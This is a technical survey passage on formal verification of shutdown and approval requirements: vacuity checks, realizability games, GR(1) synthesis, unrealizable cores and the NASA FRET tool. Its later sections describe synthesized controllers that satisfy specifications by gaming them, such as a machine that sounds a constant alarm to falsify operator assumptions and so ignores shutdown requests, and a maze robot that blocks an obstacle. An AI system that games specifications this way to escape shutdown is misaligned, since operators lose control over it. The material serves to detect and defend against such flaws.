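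In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe the IBM algorithm as efficient but applicable only to a restricted set of properties. Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea to more expressive logics and examined formulas in finer detail but, according to Purandare and Somenzi, left open whether the extra detail was practical or useful.

Testing each occurrence of a subformula separately can classify a correct controller as vacuous. Suppose the requirement has a two-step deadline, G(req → (off ∨ X off ∨ X X off)), and the two-state controller is off one step after a request and remains off. If we delete the first or third off, the formula still holds because of the second. If we delete the second, it holds because of the third. No single occurrence is needed, so the controller counts as vacuous even though it does exactly what the operator wants.

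Armoni and colleagues proposed changing all occurrences of the same part together. Deleting off everywhere gives G ¬req, which the controller violates, so off does affect whether the requirement holds. However, their definition also applies to larger parts, such as X X off. This part occurs only once and still has no effect, because the controller is faster than the deadline requires. An engineer could ignore that result or shorten the deadline.

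Changing all occurrences together is difficult when their polarities differ. In the latch G(off → X off), the first off is negative and the second positive, so neither true nor false is the hardest replacement for both. Armoni and colleagues therefore replace the part with a new variable x and require the formula to hold for every possible pattern of x over time, written ∀x. For the latch this gives ∀x. G(x → X x), which fails when x is true once and then false, so off always counts as affecting whether the latch holds.

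The two approaches give different results for the always-off machine. Testing single occurrences turns the latch into G X off, which the machine satisfies, so the latch counts as holding vacuously. Under the definition with ∀x, it does not hold vacuously, because off and every larger part of the latch affect whether the machine satisfies it.

The opposite disagreement also occurs. Suppose someone meant to specify different responses for day and night but wrote the same one twice:

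G(req → F((off ∧ night) ∨ (off ∧ ¬night)))

Here night is an input. Replacing the first night with false requires the system to be off at some time during the day, and the two-state controller fails this if night never ends. Replacing the second with true fails if day never ends. Each occurrence therefore affects the result when replaced alone. But replacing both with x gives G(req → F off), whatever values x takes over time, so the formula does not depend on the time of day. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, conclude from experience with definitions of vacuity that none is superior to all the others.

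Checking each part separately may also not be enough, because it doesn't show which idle parts we can remove together. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2004) proposes degrees of vacuity, including mutual vacuity, where several parts are idle at the same time, and looks for the largest sets of such parts. In the deadline formula, each of the three occurrences of off is idle on its own. We can also delete the first and third together, which leaves G(req → X off), or the first and second, which leaves G(req → X X off), and the controller satisfies both formulas. If we delete the second and third, G(req → off) remains, and the controller fails because it is still working when the request arrives.

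In *Vacuity in practice* (2015), Ben-David, Copty and colleagues observe that some of the finer definitions of vacuity need algorithms that require heavy computation, and that people verifying real projects do not regard every vacuity they find as a problem. A user may therefore wait a long time for results of no interest. The article concentrates on temporal antecedent failure, in which the condition of a requirement never becomes true.

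The condition may extend over several steps. For example, an operator may have to confirm a request at the next step before the system must turn off:

G((req ∧ X confirm) → X X off)

A model may contain traces with requests and traces with confirmations but none in which a confirmation directly follows a request. Searching for each signal separately would find both, even though the full condition never occurs. Replacing off with false reveals this because the resulting formula, G ¬(req ∧ X confirm), holds.

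For shutdown requirements, checking only whether the condition ever becomes true is too narrow. The always-off machine still receives requests, so the condition of G(req → F off) becomes true and the check finds nothing. The procedure therefore still has to include replacing req with true, even if the engineer ignores results about individual steps of a deadline.

### Vacuity in a set of recorded runs

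Often there is no model to check, only tests or logs. Ball and Kupferman extend vacuity to this setting and distinguish two cases. Vacuity is strong when some part of the requirement doesn't affect whether the requirement holds in all the system's runs, and weak when that part doesn't affect whether it holds in the tested runs. If fifty test runs satisfy G(req → F off) and none includes a request, all fifty also satisfy G ¬req. Either no request can reach the system, or the suite needs a test with a request.

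Each test run in their LTL version is an infinite sequence of inputs that can be described finitely, as a beginning followed by a block that repeats forever. A program can check a suite of these runs for vacuity in polynomial time by changing one occurrence at a time.

For safety requirements, they also use a monitor, a small automaton that runs beside the system and gets stuck when the requirement is violated. A monitor for the two-step deadline could have three states: no open request, one step overdue, and two steps overdue. It returns to the first state when the system turns off, and it gets stuck if the system is still on after being two steps overdue.

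The vacuity check removes one transition from the monitor and repeats the tests. If the system shut down one step after the request in every test, the suite still passes without the transition from "one step overdue" to "two steps overdue". The system may always be that fast, or the suite may lack a slow case, such as a request during a long write to disk. Ordinary coverage checks might miss this because they record which parts of the system the tests reached, and the tests may reach all of them without using every part of the requirement.

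### Checking the formula before there is a system

Some mistakes can be found from the formula alone, and the simplest checks are for satisfiability and validity. A formula that no trace satisfies contains a contradiction, and a valid formula requires nothing because every trace satisfies it. Fisman and colleagues give an example of a beginner writing a valid formula by mistake. In a shutdown version of their example, the beginner means "once off, the system stays off" and writes G(off → (off U off)). Since off U off is true whenever off is true now, every trace satisfies the formula, including one in which the system turns itself back on.

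The shutdown draft passes both checks. So does the following pair, in which a second author has added a rule to save energy:

G(req → F off) ∧ G(¬req → F off)

Each rule is reasonable alone. Together they cover every step, with or without a request, so the pair is equivalent to G F off. Every system that satisfies the pair does so vacuously, because the request makes no difference. This is called inherent vacuity, and Fisman and colleagues illustrate it with the same formula for an arbiter. Adding a second output, sleep, would make it possible to write the energy rule as intended without weakening the shutdown rule.

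Fisman and colleagues give two definitions of inherent vacuity and prove them equivalent. A formula is inherently vacuous under the first definition if it is equivalent to one of its own strengthened versions. It is inherently vacuous under the second if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously, though the idle part may differ between systems.

If no single part of the formula is idle in all the systems that satisfy it, then each part plays a role in at least one of those systems. Their argument takes one such system for each part and combines them into a large system that can begin as any of them. The large system satisfies the formula because each of its components does, and no part is idle in it because each part plays a role in some component. For reactive systems, a few extra inputs that do not appear in the formula can select the component.

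The first definition gives an algorithm, which is to check whether any trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬φ′, where φ is the formula and φ′ is φ with the new letter x in place of the part under test. If no trace does, φ is inherently vacuous. In the energy example, φ′ is equivalent to G F off whatever values x takes, so a trace satisfying φ ∧ ¬φ′ would have to both satisfy and violate G F off.

Checking for inherent vacuity takes polynomial space, like satisfiability. When the formula has inputs and outputs and only reactive systems matter, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, like realizability. In these broad terms, checking for inherent vacuity is therefore no harder than the most basic check in each setting, and it gives more information.

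The original shutdown draft is not inherently vacuous, because the two-state controller satisfies it non-vacuously. Fisman and colleagues offer a stricter check for use before implementation. It flags a formula if one of its strengthened versions is realizable, meaning that at least one system satisfies the original vacuously. The always-off machine realizes G F off, so the check flags the shutdown draft and identifies req as the part a synthesised controller might ignore. G ¬req is not realizable, because the operator sets req.

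Adding ¬off W req, which forbids shutdown before a request, removes the warning. The strengthened version becomes G F off ∧ (¬off W req). No machine can satisfy this formula, because if nobody ever makes a request, the first conjunct requires shutdowns and the second forbids them. The other replacements also give unrealizable formulas, so every machine that satisfies the new requirement does so non-vacuously. Such a machine can still shut down late or only briefly.

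The stricter option can also warn about harmless choices. G(req → F(off ∨ manual)) lets the system answer a request by turning off or by handing over control. Deleting either alternative leaves a realizable formula, so the check warns about both. Fisman and colleagues discuss a similar formula with two kinds of grant and suggest that the specifier may realize both should be required. With off and manual, the specifier may have wanted to give the system a choice.

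These checks can miss a vacuity that depends on arithmetic. Suppose a specification says that the battery loses one unit at every working step, that nothing recharges it, and that an empty battery turns the system off for good. The system must then turn off eventually, so the rule about requests adds nothing. The check cannot find this if the formula represents "the battery is empty" by a single letter and does not encode the arithmetic.

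*Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2024) gives an example in which a variable x must eventually exceed 10,000. The other rules already ensure this, because under them x either receives a value above 10,000 or keeps increasing forever. Standard translations replace each comparison with a propositional letter and lose how the comparisons are related arithmetically. Heim and Dimitrova keep the arithmetic and use it to recognise requirements that the others imply, which can simplify the synthesis problem. Their prototype performed better than existing tools on their benchmarks.

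### How common vacuity is

The best-known figure comes from the IBM group, as quoted by Ball and Kupferman: about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first formal-verification runs of a new hardware design. This figure summarizes the group's experience and does not come from a controlled study. It also covers only first runs, when modelling mistakes are probably most common, so it is not an estimate of the share of vacuous proofs in finished projects.

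Fisman and colleagues report a second case, from an experiment by Chockler and Strichman on a real hardware block with 50 formulas. In one set of 17 formulas, 9 were redundant, meaning that the remaining formulas already implied them. Redundancy is a mild form of inherent vacuity. For example, G(req → F off) becomes redundant once the specification also includes the version with a two-step deadline, and deleting it would not change which systems comply. Finding 9 redundant formulas out of 17 suggests that the engineers had lost track of how their requirements were related, though it does not mean there were nine faults.

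Fisman and colleagues explain how this happens. Several people may each specify one aspect of a design without noticing how their rules combine. Specification languages also let an author name a formula and use it inside others, so two requirements may share more signals than they appear to. Other cases come from typing errors and misunderstandings of the logic.

For reactive synthesis, the main evidence comes from *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020). GR(1) is a fragment of LTL for which synthesis takes much less computation than for full LTL. A GR(1) specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system, and each describes the initial state, restricts single steps, or requires something to happen infinitely often. G(req → F off) has none of these forms. A common solution is to add a variable, pending, which is true while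 a request is unanswered, and use the guarantee G F ¬pending.

Maoz and Shalom define vacuity for whole elements of a specification and for individual values in a variable's domain. They detect it by reduction to LTL satisfiability, specialised for GR(1), and extend the method to formulas about the past, monitors and ready-made patterns. They also compute a vacuity core, which narrows down the cause. In a specification with forty rules, the core can show that the deadline rule makes the draft shutdown requirement redundant, which is much more useful than knowing only that the draft is redundant.

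They found that vacuities were common in benchmarks from the literature and that their tool could detect them efficiently. Removing vacuous elements could also shorten synthesis time significantly. Their result on these published specifications supports the IBM group's impression, but the benchmarks are not a random sample of industrial work, and none of this evidence concerns shutdown requirements for AI systems in particular.

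### When vacuity is intended

Engineers write some rules hoping they will never apply. For example, G(overheat → X off) requires a machine to be off one step after it overheats. Suppose the controller also slows the machine down long before it gets too hot, and the model includes how heat builds up. Then overheat is never true (G ¬overheat holds), and the rule is vacuous because the rest of the design works. Deleting the rule or treating the result as a fault would be a mistake.

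But the vacuous proof provides no evidence that the emergency shutdown works. The engineer can get that evidence by checking the controller without the heat model, so that overheat may become true at any step. The rule should hold there too, with an interesting witness in which the machine overheats and turns off. The engineer can also make G ¬overheat a separate requirement for the full model. If someone later changes the cooling and this requirement fails, the emergency rule will already be in place and tested.

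Fisman and colleagues likewise advise against always replacing a vacuous specification with its simpler equivalent. Two rules that now have the same effect may need different refinements later, or an assumption that makes one of them redundant may disappear. But for synthesis they prefer the simpler version because it gives a smaller system in less time.

Harmless routine behavior can also trigger the test. Suppose a machine turns off immediately on request and also turns off every midnight for maintenance. It satisfies G F off, so req is idle in the shutdown draft, even though the machine responds correctly to requests. The warning still points to a weakness in the requirement, because a machine that did not respond to requests and turned off only at midnight would satisfy it too. If the requirement includes a deadline of a few seconds, the strengthened formula requires the machine to be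 off at least once every few seconds, all day. The first machine violates that formula, so the warning disappears, and the machine that turns off only at midnight violates the requirement itself.

The emergency argument does not apply to a missing shutdown request. An operator may never want to stop the system, but the model should still contain runs in which the operator requests a shutdown. If G ¬req holds in the full model, those runs are missing, and someone has to find out why.

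## Checking whether any system can meet the requirement

An author who finds that a shutdown requirement holds vacuously will usually make it stricter, and may make it so strict that no system can meet it. The author can detect this with a realizability check before anyone has built or modelled a system. A positive result shows only that some system can meet the requirement, and that system may be one that is always off.

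### A game between system and environment

In the late 1950s, Alonzo Church posed the underlying problem of deciding whether any circuit can meet a given condition on its inputs and outputs and, if so, constructing one. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied the problem for temporal logic in 1989. Martín Abadi, Leslie Lamport and Pierre Wolper also published work on realizable and unrealizable specifications that year.

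Researchers now usually describe the problem as a game. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (Bloem, Egly and colleagues, 2016) describes an environment player that chooses the inputs and tries to violate the specification, and a system player that chooses the outputs and tries to satisfy it. The play never ends and produces one trace. A strategy is a rule for choosing a player's next move based on the moves so far. The specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins against every sequence of inputs.

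The game models the operator as an opponent because the requirement has to hold whatever the operator does, even though real operators rarely try to defeat their machines.

Bloem and colleagues use the game to explain why realizability is harder than model checking. In model checking, only the inputs are unknown, and the tool searches for a sequence of inputs that violates the requirement. In the game, the system is also unknown, so at every step there must be a suitable output for every input.

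*Validity-Guided Synthesis of Reactive Systems from Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Katis, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a game between Cinderella and her stepmother. Each of five buckets can hold up to two units of water. In each round the stepmother distributes one unit over the buckets and Cinderella empties two neighbouring ones. Cinderella can prevent an overflow forever, so her specification is realizable. If the stepmother may pour as much as she likes, she can put three units into one bucket and win immediately. Whether a specification is realizable therefore depends on what it assumes about the environment.

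Whether a system can meet the requirement also depends on whether it chooses its output before or after reading the input in each step. *Efficient Reactive Synthesis* (Ye and Ruess, 2024) defines realizability for programs that read the input first, as a Mealy machine does. A Moore machine chooses its output first, so no Moore machine realizes G(req ↔ off). Anyone using a tool has to find out which order it assumes. The examples below use the Moore order unless otherwise noted.

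### Requiring useful work

To exclude the always-off machine, an author might require the system to do some work:

(¬off W req) ∧ G(req → X G off) ∧ G(off → ¬work) ∧ G F work

In words, the system does not turn off before a request, is permanently off from the step after a request, never works while off, and works infinitely often.

The trace {work}, {work}, {work}, … meets all four conditions, so the specification is satisfiable, but no system realizes it. If the operator makes a request at step 0, the system has to be off from step 1 onward. It can work only at step 0, so G F work fails. This single request is a counterstrategy, a way of choosing inputs that makes every system violate the specification.

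The fault is in the last condition, which demands work even after a shutdown. The author probably meant that the system should keep working as long as nobody asks it to stop:

(¬off W req) ∧ G(req → X G off) ∧ G(off → ¬work) ∧ ((G ¬req) → G F work)

The two-state controller, which works until a request and then stays off, realizes this specification. If the first request comes at step i, the machine is On through step i and Off from step i + 1, so it shuts down only after a request and then stays off. It never works while off, because neither state outputs both signals. If no request ever comes, it stays On and works at every step.

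The condition (G ¬req) → G F work requires the machine to work infinitely often only in runs without a request. But the machine's actions cannot depend on future requests, so it must keep returning to work until one arrives. If it stopped working for good at step 100, before any request, it would violate the condition in the run where the operator never makes one. As with the delay in the shutdown draft, the number of states limits how long the machine can stay idle. While waiting for a request, a machine with n states must work at least once in every n steps.

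### How a tool decides the game

Safety requirements are the simplest case. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, call a state viable if the system can always continue from it. With A for the assumptions about the environment and R for the rules the system must follow at each step, the definition is

Viable(s) = ∀a (A(s, a) → ∃s′ (R(s, a, s′) ∧ Viable(s′))).

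A state is viable if, for every input a that the assumptions allow, there is a next state s′ that follows the rules and is also viable. The specification is realizable if at least one permitted initial state is viable.

This definition is circular, so an algorithm starts with all states and removes those from which some input leaves no acceptable next state. It repeats this with the remaining states until it finds no more to remove. The four contradictory lines from the deadlocked shutdown model are a small example: the machine starts working, it never works while off, work continues at the next step, and a request leads to off at the next step.

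1. The possible states are {work}, {off} and {}, since work and off are never true together.
2. If a request comes in {work}, the next state must contain both work and off. No such state exists, so the algorithm removes {work}.
3. From {off} and {}, the machine can always move to {off}, so both remain.
4. The machine has to start in {work}, which is no longer available, so the rules are unrealizable.

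The realizability check finds the fault that the model checker missed, because it requires the system to have a next step after every input.

This is not enough for requirements with F, since no single step violates them. The standard method translates the formula into a deterministic automaton that reads the trace and assigns a number to each of its states. A trace satisfies the formula if the highest number that recurs forever is even. For G F work, the automaton can assign 2 to the state it reaches after a step with work and 1 to the state it reaches after a step without. If the system works infinitely often, the highest recurring number is 2, and otherwise it is 1. The players then play the game on the automaton's states.

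The translation can produce up to 2^(2^O(n)) states for a formula of length n, according to Heim and Dimitrova. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O, that is about 4 billion states for length 5 and 18 billion billion for length 6. Pnueli and Rosner showed that the doubly exponential complexity is inherent in the problem. For safety specifications, Bloem and colleagues put the worst case at a single exponential.

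Replacing F off with a deadline of k steps can often reduce the computation needed for the check. Any system that meets the deadline also meets the original requirement, but if no system can meet the deadline, k may just be too small. Bloem and colleagues add that choosing the smallest achievable k can produce a system that reacts faster.

The GR(1) fragment keeps some liveness at a moderate cost. Its main formula has the form

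(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ).

If the environment makes each condition a₁ to aₘ true infinitely often, the system must do the same for g₁ to gₙ. None of these conditions contains a temporal operator. Further rules describe the initial state and the permitted steps, which together define the game's states and moves. According to Ye and Ruess, solving the game takes time proportional to N³, where N is the number of states. They point out that N can be exponential. Each added true-or-false variable can double the number of states, so 20 variables can give about a million.

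The repaired shutdown specification fits this fragment if we add an output, seen, that records whether a request came at an earlier step:

- At step 0, seen is false.
- At every later step, seen is true exactly if seen or req was true one step before.
- At every step, off is true exactly if seen is true.
- The system never works while off.
- G F (work ∨ seen).

The first four lines are rules about the start and single steps, and the last is the only recurring goal. For Moore machines, this version means the same as the repaired formula. On its own, ¬off W req would also permit shutdown in the same step as the first request, but a Moore machine cannot ensure that the two coincide.

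Ye and Ruess propose another fragment, GXU, which consists mostly of rules of the form "when this trigger occurs, that response follows". They report that deciding whether a GXU specification is realizable takes time cubic in the length of the specification, rather than in the number of states. GXU can express G(req → F off) directly, while GR(1) needs an extra variable.

None of these bounds applies if a specification contains quantities without fixed limits, such as unrestricted speeds or battery levels. The problem is then undecidable in general, and a tool may return "unknown".

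### What a positive answer leaves open

The tool reports that the approval draft, G(act → ok), is realizable in both versions of the game. A Mealy machine can read ok first and act exactly when it is true. A Moore machine must choose whether to act before it reads ok, so the only one that satisfies the draft is the one that never acts.

The repaired version, ¬act ∧ G(X act → ok), lets a Moore machine act, but withdrawing permission takes effect one step late. In the trace {ok}, {act}, {}, …, the machine acts at step 1 although the operator is no longer approving. This trace satisfies the repaired formula but violates the original.

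To find out whether a realizable specification φ allows some behaviour, an author can add a formula δ that describes the behaviour and check whether φ ∧ δ is also realizable. By definition, a system realizes φ ∧ δ if and only if all its traces satisfy both formulas. If δ describes a degenerate behaviour, such as G off, and φ ∧ δ is realizable, then some system complies with the specification and is always off.

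The same probe can test for useful behaviour, but then "unrealizable" is the bad answer. For approval, δ could be (G ok) → F act, meaning that a system with permanent approval acts at least once. Adding this to G(act → ok) gives a specification that is unrealizable for Moore machines, because the operator can approve until the system acts and withhold approval at that step. Adding it to the repaired version gives a realizable specification.

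Applied to the shutdown draft and the repaired shutdown specification, the probe gives these results:

| Behaviour | Added formula | Draft G(req → F off) | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | G off | Realizable | Unrealizable |
| Never works | G ¬work | Realizable | Unrealizable |
| On at step 3 after a request at step 0 | req → X X X ¬off | Realizable | Unrealizable |
| Never works two steps in a row | G(work → X ¬work) | Realizable | Realizable |
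| Helper program always running | G child | Realizable | Realizable |
| No request ever comes | G ¬req | Unrealizable | Unrealizable |

The third row covers both the machine that shuts down late and the one that turns off briefly and starts again. Its formula describes a single situation because a system could still comply while delaying after only some requests. If we had added G(req → X ¬off) to the draft instead, the result would have been unrealizable, because an operator who makes a request at every step would keep the system on forever. That result would have ruled out only systems that delay after every request.

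The repaired specification still allows a machine that works half the time, or one step in a million. Replacing (G ¬req) → G F work with work W req excludes these machines by requiring work at every step until a request comes, but it also forbids pauses for maintenance. The helper program passes because child does not appear in the specification.

G ¬req, in the last row, is unrealizable because the game gives the environment full control of req. The game therefore cannot represent a system that cuts the button's wire, so the result does not show that a real system would be unable to keep req false. For the same reason, a realizability check does not detect a request line stuck at false in a separate model.

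Fisman and colleagues' stricter vacuity check is a special case of the probe in which δ is each strengthened version of the formula in turn. It therefore finds only behaviours that can be described by replacing part of the formula, while the probe can be used to check for any behaviour that LTL can express.

Engineers have found degenerate solutions of this kind in practice. Mavridou and colleagues studied a medical infusion pump that was required to set the commanded flow to zero in modes 0 and 1. Earlier researchers had found the pump's requirements unrealizable and blamed a conflict between this requirement and another about the flow rate. The NASA group later found that these two did not conflict on their own, since a pump could satisfy both by never entering modes 0 or 1. The conflict arose only with a third requirement, which forced the pump into mode 1 for certain inputs.

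The same group also tested the checker on requirements for an experimental aircraft that can hover and fly forward. They deliberately inserted a contradiction, that the aircraft must fly faster than 30 knots in hover mode, and left out the rule that it starts in that mode. To their surprise, the checker reported that the requirements were realizable, because the controller could choose the mode and so avoid hovering. When they restored the starting rule, the requirements became unrealizable.

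### Explaining a negative answer

For the first version of the shutdown specification, the counterstrategy is to make a request at step 0. For larger specifications, it may be a machine that reacts to each of the system's moves, which is harder to understand. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*. A shield is a component that watches a trained agent and replaces any action that would break a rule. If the rules are unrealizable, no shield can guarantee them.

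Their method fixes a number of steps k, writes out the specification for those steps, and searches for environment moves that lead to a violation whatever the system does. One of their examples has an integer input x and an integer output y. If x is below 2, y must be greater than 1 at the next step. If x is at least 2, y must be less than x at the same step.

The search finds nothing with k = 1, but with k = 2 it finds x = 1 followed by x = 2. The first move requires y to be greater than 1 at the second step, and the second requires it to be less than 2, so no integer value of y works. The engineer can understand the failure from these two values of x without studying a complete strategy.

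The method applies to safety specifications, so for shutdown we have to replace G F work with a deadline, such as work at least once in any three consecutive steps:

G(work ∨ X work ∨ X X work)

After a request at step 0, the system is off and cannot work at steps 1, 2 and 3. The violation is complete at step 3, so the shortest unrolling that reveals it has four steps.

Rodríguez and colleagues call an explanation unconditional if the environment's moves are fixed in advance, as they are here. Some failures have no unconditional explanation. In the approval example with the added demand for action, no fixed list of approvals and refusals defeats every choice of actions. If the list contains only approvals, the system can satisfy the specification by acting once, and if it contains a refusal, the system can satisfy it by never acting. The operator has to see the action before refusing, so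 the explanation is conditional.

Any explanation the method finds proves that the specification is unrealizable, but the specification may still be unrealizable if the method finds no unconditional explanation. The conditional search finds every defeat that the environment can force within k steps, but the engineer has to choose k.

Tools can also point to the requirements responsible. An unrealizable core is a set of requirements that no system can meet together, although some system could meet them if any one were removed. In the first shutdown specification, the core consists of these three:

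- G(req → X G off)
- G(off → ¬work)
- G F work

Without the first requirement, a system could work forever and ignore requests; without the second, it could work while off; and without the third, it could turn off after a request and never work again. The remaining requirement, ¬off W req, is not in the core because the specification is still unrealizable without it. The author has to decide which of the three core requirements to weaken. Weakening the second to allow work during shutdown, for instance, would make the specification realizable.

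A requirement can also form a core by itself. When Mavridou and colleagues divided the requirements for part of a NASA flight control system into independent groups, they found a requirement that mentioned only inputs but was written as a guarantee by the system, which does not control inputs. Writing ¬off U req instead of ¬off W req is a similar mistake, because no system can satisfy the first formula if the operator never makes a request.

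Other tools suggest changing the assumptions instead. Ye and Ruess give the example G(a → X b) ∧ G(b → X ¬b), with input a and output b. If a is true at two steps in a row, b must be both true and false at the step after. They repair this by adding the assumption G(a → X ¬a), which says that a is never true twice in a row. If a stands for req and b for off, the repair requires the operator not to make requests at two consecutive steps.

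This kind of repair can be disastrous for shutdown. A request at any step makes the version with G F work impossible to satisfy, so the only assumption that helps is G ¬req, meaning that no request ever comes. Under this assumption, a machine that always works and cannot turn off realizes the specification. The tool would have resolved the conflict by removing the operator's power to stop the machine. The correct repair was to weaken the guarantee, because the guarantee was at fault.

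### Who controls the aircraft

The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), developed at NASA, translates requirements from restricted English into temporal logic and checks whether they are realizable. Its developers have applied it to ten problems that Lockheed Martin Aeronautics published to test verification methods. *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh et al., 2020) describes one problem as an abstraction of an advanced autopilot that works with a separate sensor platform to operate safely near hazardous obstacles. Several of the problem's rules determine when control passes between the autopilot and the pilot.

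Katis, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) use two of these rules to demonstrate the check in *Capture, Analyze, Diagnose*:

- When the pilot is in control and the sensor data is good, the autopilot changes from MANEUVER to STANDBY and stays there for the next 5 ticks.
- When the system is supported and the sensor data is good, the autopilot changes from MANEUVER to TRANSITION within the next 5 ticks.

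Suppose the autopilot is in MANEUVER, the system is supported, the sensor data is good, and the pilot takes control. The first rule requires the autopilot to stay in STANDBY for five ticks, and the second requires it to reach TRANSITION during the same five ticks. Some traces still satisfy both rules, such as those in which the pilot never takes control, so the rules pass a satisfiability check.

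The tool reports the pair as a minimal unrealizable core. If the autopilot could avoid ever entering MANEUVER, it would satisfy both rules vacuously and the pair would be realizable. The formal model evidently does not allow this, whereas the infusion pump could avoid two of its modes.

The challenge's requirements contain a simpler conflict of the same type. In TRANSITION, the autopilot must go to STANDBY if the pilot is in control, and to NOMINAL if the system is supported and the sensor data is good. These conditions can all hold at once. In both cases the requirements do not specify whether the pilot's control takes priority. An engineer could settle this by applying the autopilot's own transitions only while the pilot is not in control and by cancelling any open deadline when the pilot takes over.

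Mavridou and colleagues (2021) divided the full challenge's 13 requirements into three groups with no outputs in common, so that the tool could check each group separately. One group was realizable and two were not. Checking all 13 requirements together took about 25 minutes with the more reliable of their two algorithms, and checking the groups took less than seven seconds. Checking the groups separately gives the same answer as checking them together if the assumptions concern only inputs.

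They also found an override conflict in a controller for mixing liquids. The controller must open a valve when someone presses the start button and the tank is not yet filled to the first level, and it must close the same valve when someone presses the emergency button. If both conditions hold at the same step, no controller can comply. The emergency rule looks complete when read alone, and an engineer testing one button at a time would probably not notice the conflict.

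These conflicts come from benchmark requirements, so they are not evidence of faults in aircraft or machines in service. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) provides better evidence that the check finds errors that people miss. The paper reports that, for one component of NASA's flight control system, the analysis found an error missed by both the engineers who wrote the requirements and those who formalized them, and returned a counterexample.

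According to a comparison by Katis and colleagues, FRET handles unbounded numbers but not liveness, while the tools Spectra and RATSY handle liveness but only finitely many states. An author who wants to check G(req → F off) in FRET therefore has to add a deadline to the requirement first.

FRET's English is also easy to misread, because a condition introduced by "when" or "if" triggers a requirement only at the moment it becomes true. Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues had to rewrite an autopilot rule because, when its condition held for two consecutive steps, their first version required a response only at the first. If a shutdown rule were written in that form, an operator who held the button down would trigger only one response, and the system could then start again while the button was still pressed.

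These checks can give a wrong answer or none. The faster of the two algorithms in the 2021 study may report that a realizable specification is unrealizable. For a system that compares three redundant signals, it reported "unrealizable", while the slower, more reliable algorithm reported "realizable". For an autopilot simulation with nonlinear arithmetic, neither algorithm determined whether the whole specification was realizable.

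*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes conflicts among the requirements for a robot that helps people dress, as well as several errors caused by leaving the initial state underspecified. The team repeated the check after changing the requirements, since a fix in one place can create a conflict elsewhere. Some requirements included probabilities, which FRET removes before checking. For example, it would treat "off at the next step with probability at least 0.99" as "always off at the next step", so it could report a conflict that would not exist if the system were allowed to fail one time in a hundred.

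## Checking the assumptions made about the human and the environment

Few systems can do their job regardless of what the people and machines around them do, so a realizable specification usually has the form "assumptions → guarantees". *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) explains that guarantees describe what the controller can enforce, and assumptions describe what its designers expect of the environment. Because this formula is an implication, it is true whenever the assumptions are false. A system that can make them false can therefore satisfy the specification without keeping any of its guarantees.

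### Why specifications contain assumptions

*A LTL Fragment for GR(1)-Synthesis* (2011) recommends the implication because a synthesized system must satisfy its specification for every sequence of inputs, and some sequences make this impossible. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe an arbiter that may grant access only while an external signal, a, is on. If a stays off forever, the arbiter cannot answer any request, so its specification is unrealizable. Adding the assumption that a is on infinitely often (G F a) makes it realizable.

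A system that needs a person's approval has the same difficulty. Suppose it must meet these guarantees:

- It acts only if it had approval one step before: ¬act ∧ G(X act → ok).
- It turns off only after a request, and then permanently: (¬off W req) ∧ G(req → X G off).
- It never acts while off: G(off → ¬act).
- It keeps acting until it is off: G F (act ∨ off).

No system can meet the specification if the operator never approves anything and never requests a shutdown. The system is not allowed to act without approval or to turn off without a request, so it violates the last guarantee. The specification writer therefore assumes that the operator approves infinitely often, G F ok. With this assumption, a three-state machine meets the specification. It waits, acts one step after each approval, and turns off permanently one step after a request.

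### An alarm that cancels the shutdown rule

Now suppose the system also has an output, alarm. A careful operator investigates an alarm before approving anything, so the author adds a second assumption, G(alarm → X ¬ok), which says that approval never comes straight after an alarm. Each assumption is a reasonable description of the operator. But consider a machine with one state that sounds the alarm at every step and does nothing else:

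{alarm}, {alarm, req}, {alarm}, {alarm}, …

From step 1 onward, every step follows an alarm. The second assumption is false if the operator approves at any of these steps, and the first is false if the operator never does. Since one assumption always fails, the implication holds on every trace, and the machine satisfies the specification even though it never acts and ignores the shutdown request. It is also smaller than the three-state machine, so a tool that looks for the smallest solution would return it instead.

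Adding a guarantee that the system sounds the alarm only after a fault doesn't prevent this, because the new guarantee is on the same side of the implication as the others. The system violates it, but the assumptions are still false, so the whole formula is still true.

Synthesis tools have produced systems that satisfy a specification by making its assumptions about the environment false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives the example of a robot in a maze with six cells. The robot has to visit two opposite corners infinitely often, and a moving obstacle can block the passage between them. The specification assumes that the obstacle also visits the other two corners infinitely often, so it must keep clearing the passage. Instead of a robot that waits for the obstacle to pass, the widely used tool slugs produced one that moves into one of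 the obstacle's corners, or into the passage, and stays there forever. The obstacle can then no longer keep visiting both of its corners, so the assumption is false and the specification is satisfied even though the robot stops visiting its own corners.

### Strict and plain implication

Some tools use a stricter reading of "assumptions → guarantees". *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in slugs, in which the system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its initial and safety assumptions. If the environment breaks a liveness assumption, the system is released only from its liveness guarantees.

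In the alarm example, G(alarm → X ¬ok) is a safety assumption and G F ok is a liveness assumption. For a shutdown one step after a request, the strict reading amounts to

(req → X off) W (alarm ∧ X ok).

In words, the system answers every request at the next step, unless and until the operator approves straight after an alarm. The one-state machine fails this test because, in the trace above, it should be off at step 2 and the operator has not broken the rule about alarms.

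A slightly better machine, which sounds the alarm until a request comes and then turns off permanently, also passes. It keeps all its safety guarantees, and because the constant alarm prevents any approval, it no longer has to meet the liveness guarantee G F (act ∨ off). An operator can shut this machine down but cannot get any work out of it. The robot in the maze has the same fault, which is why slugs could produce it even under the strict reading.

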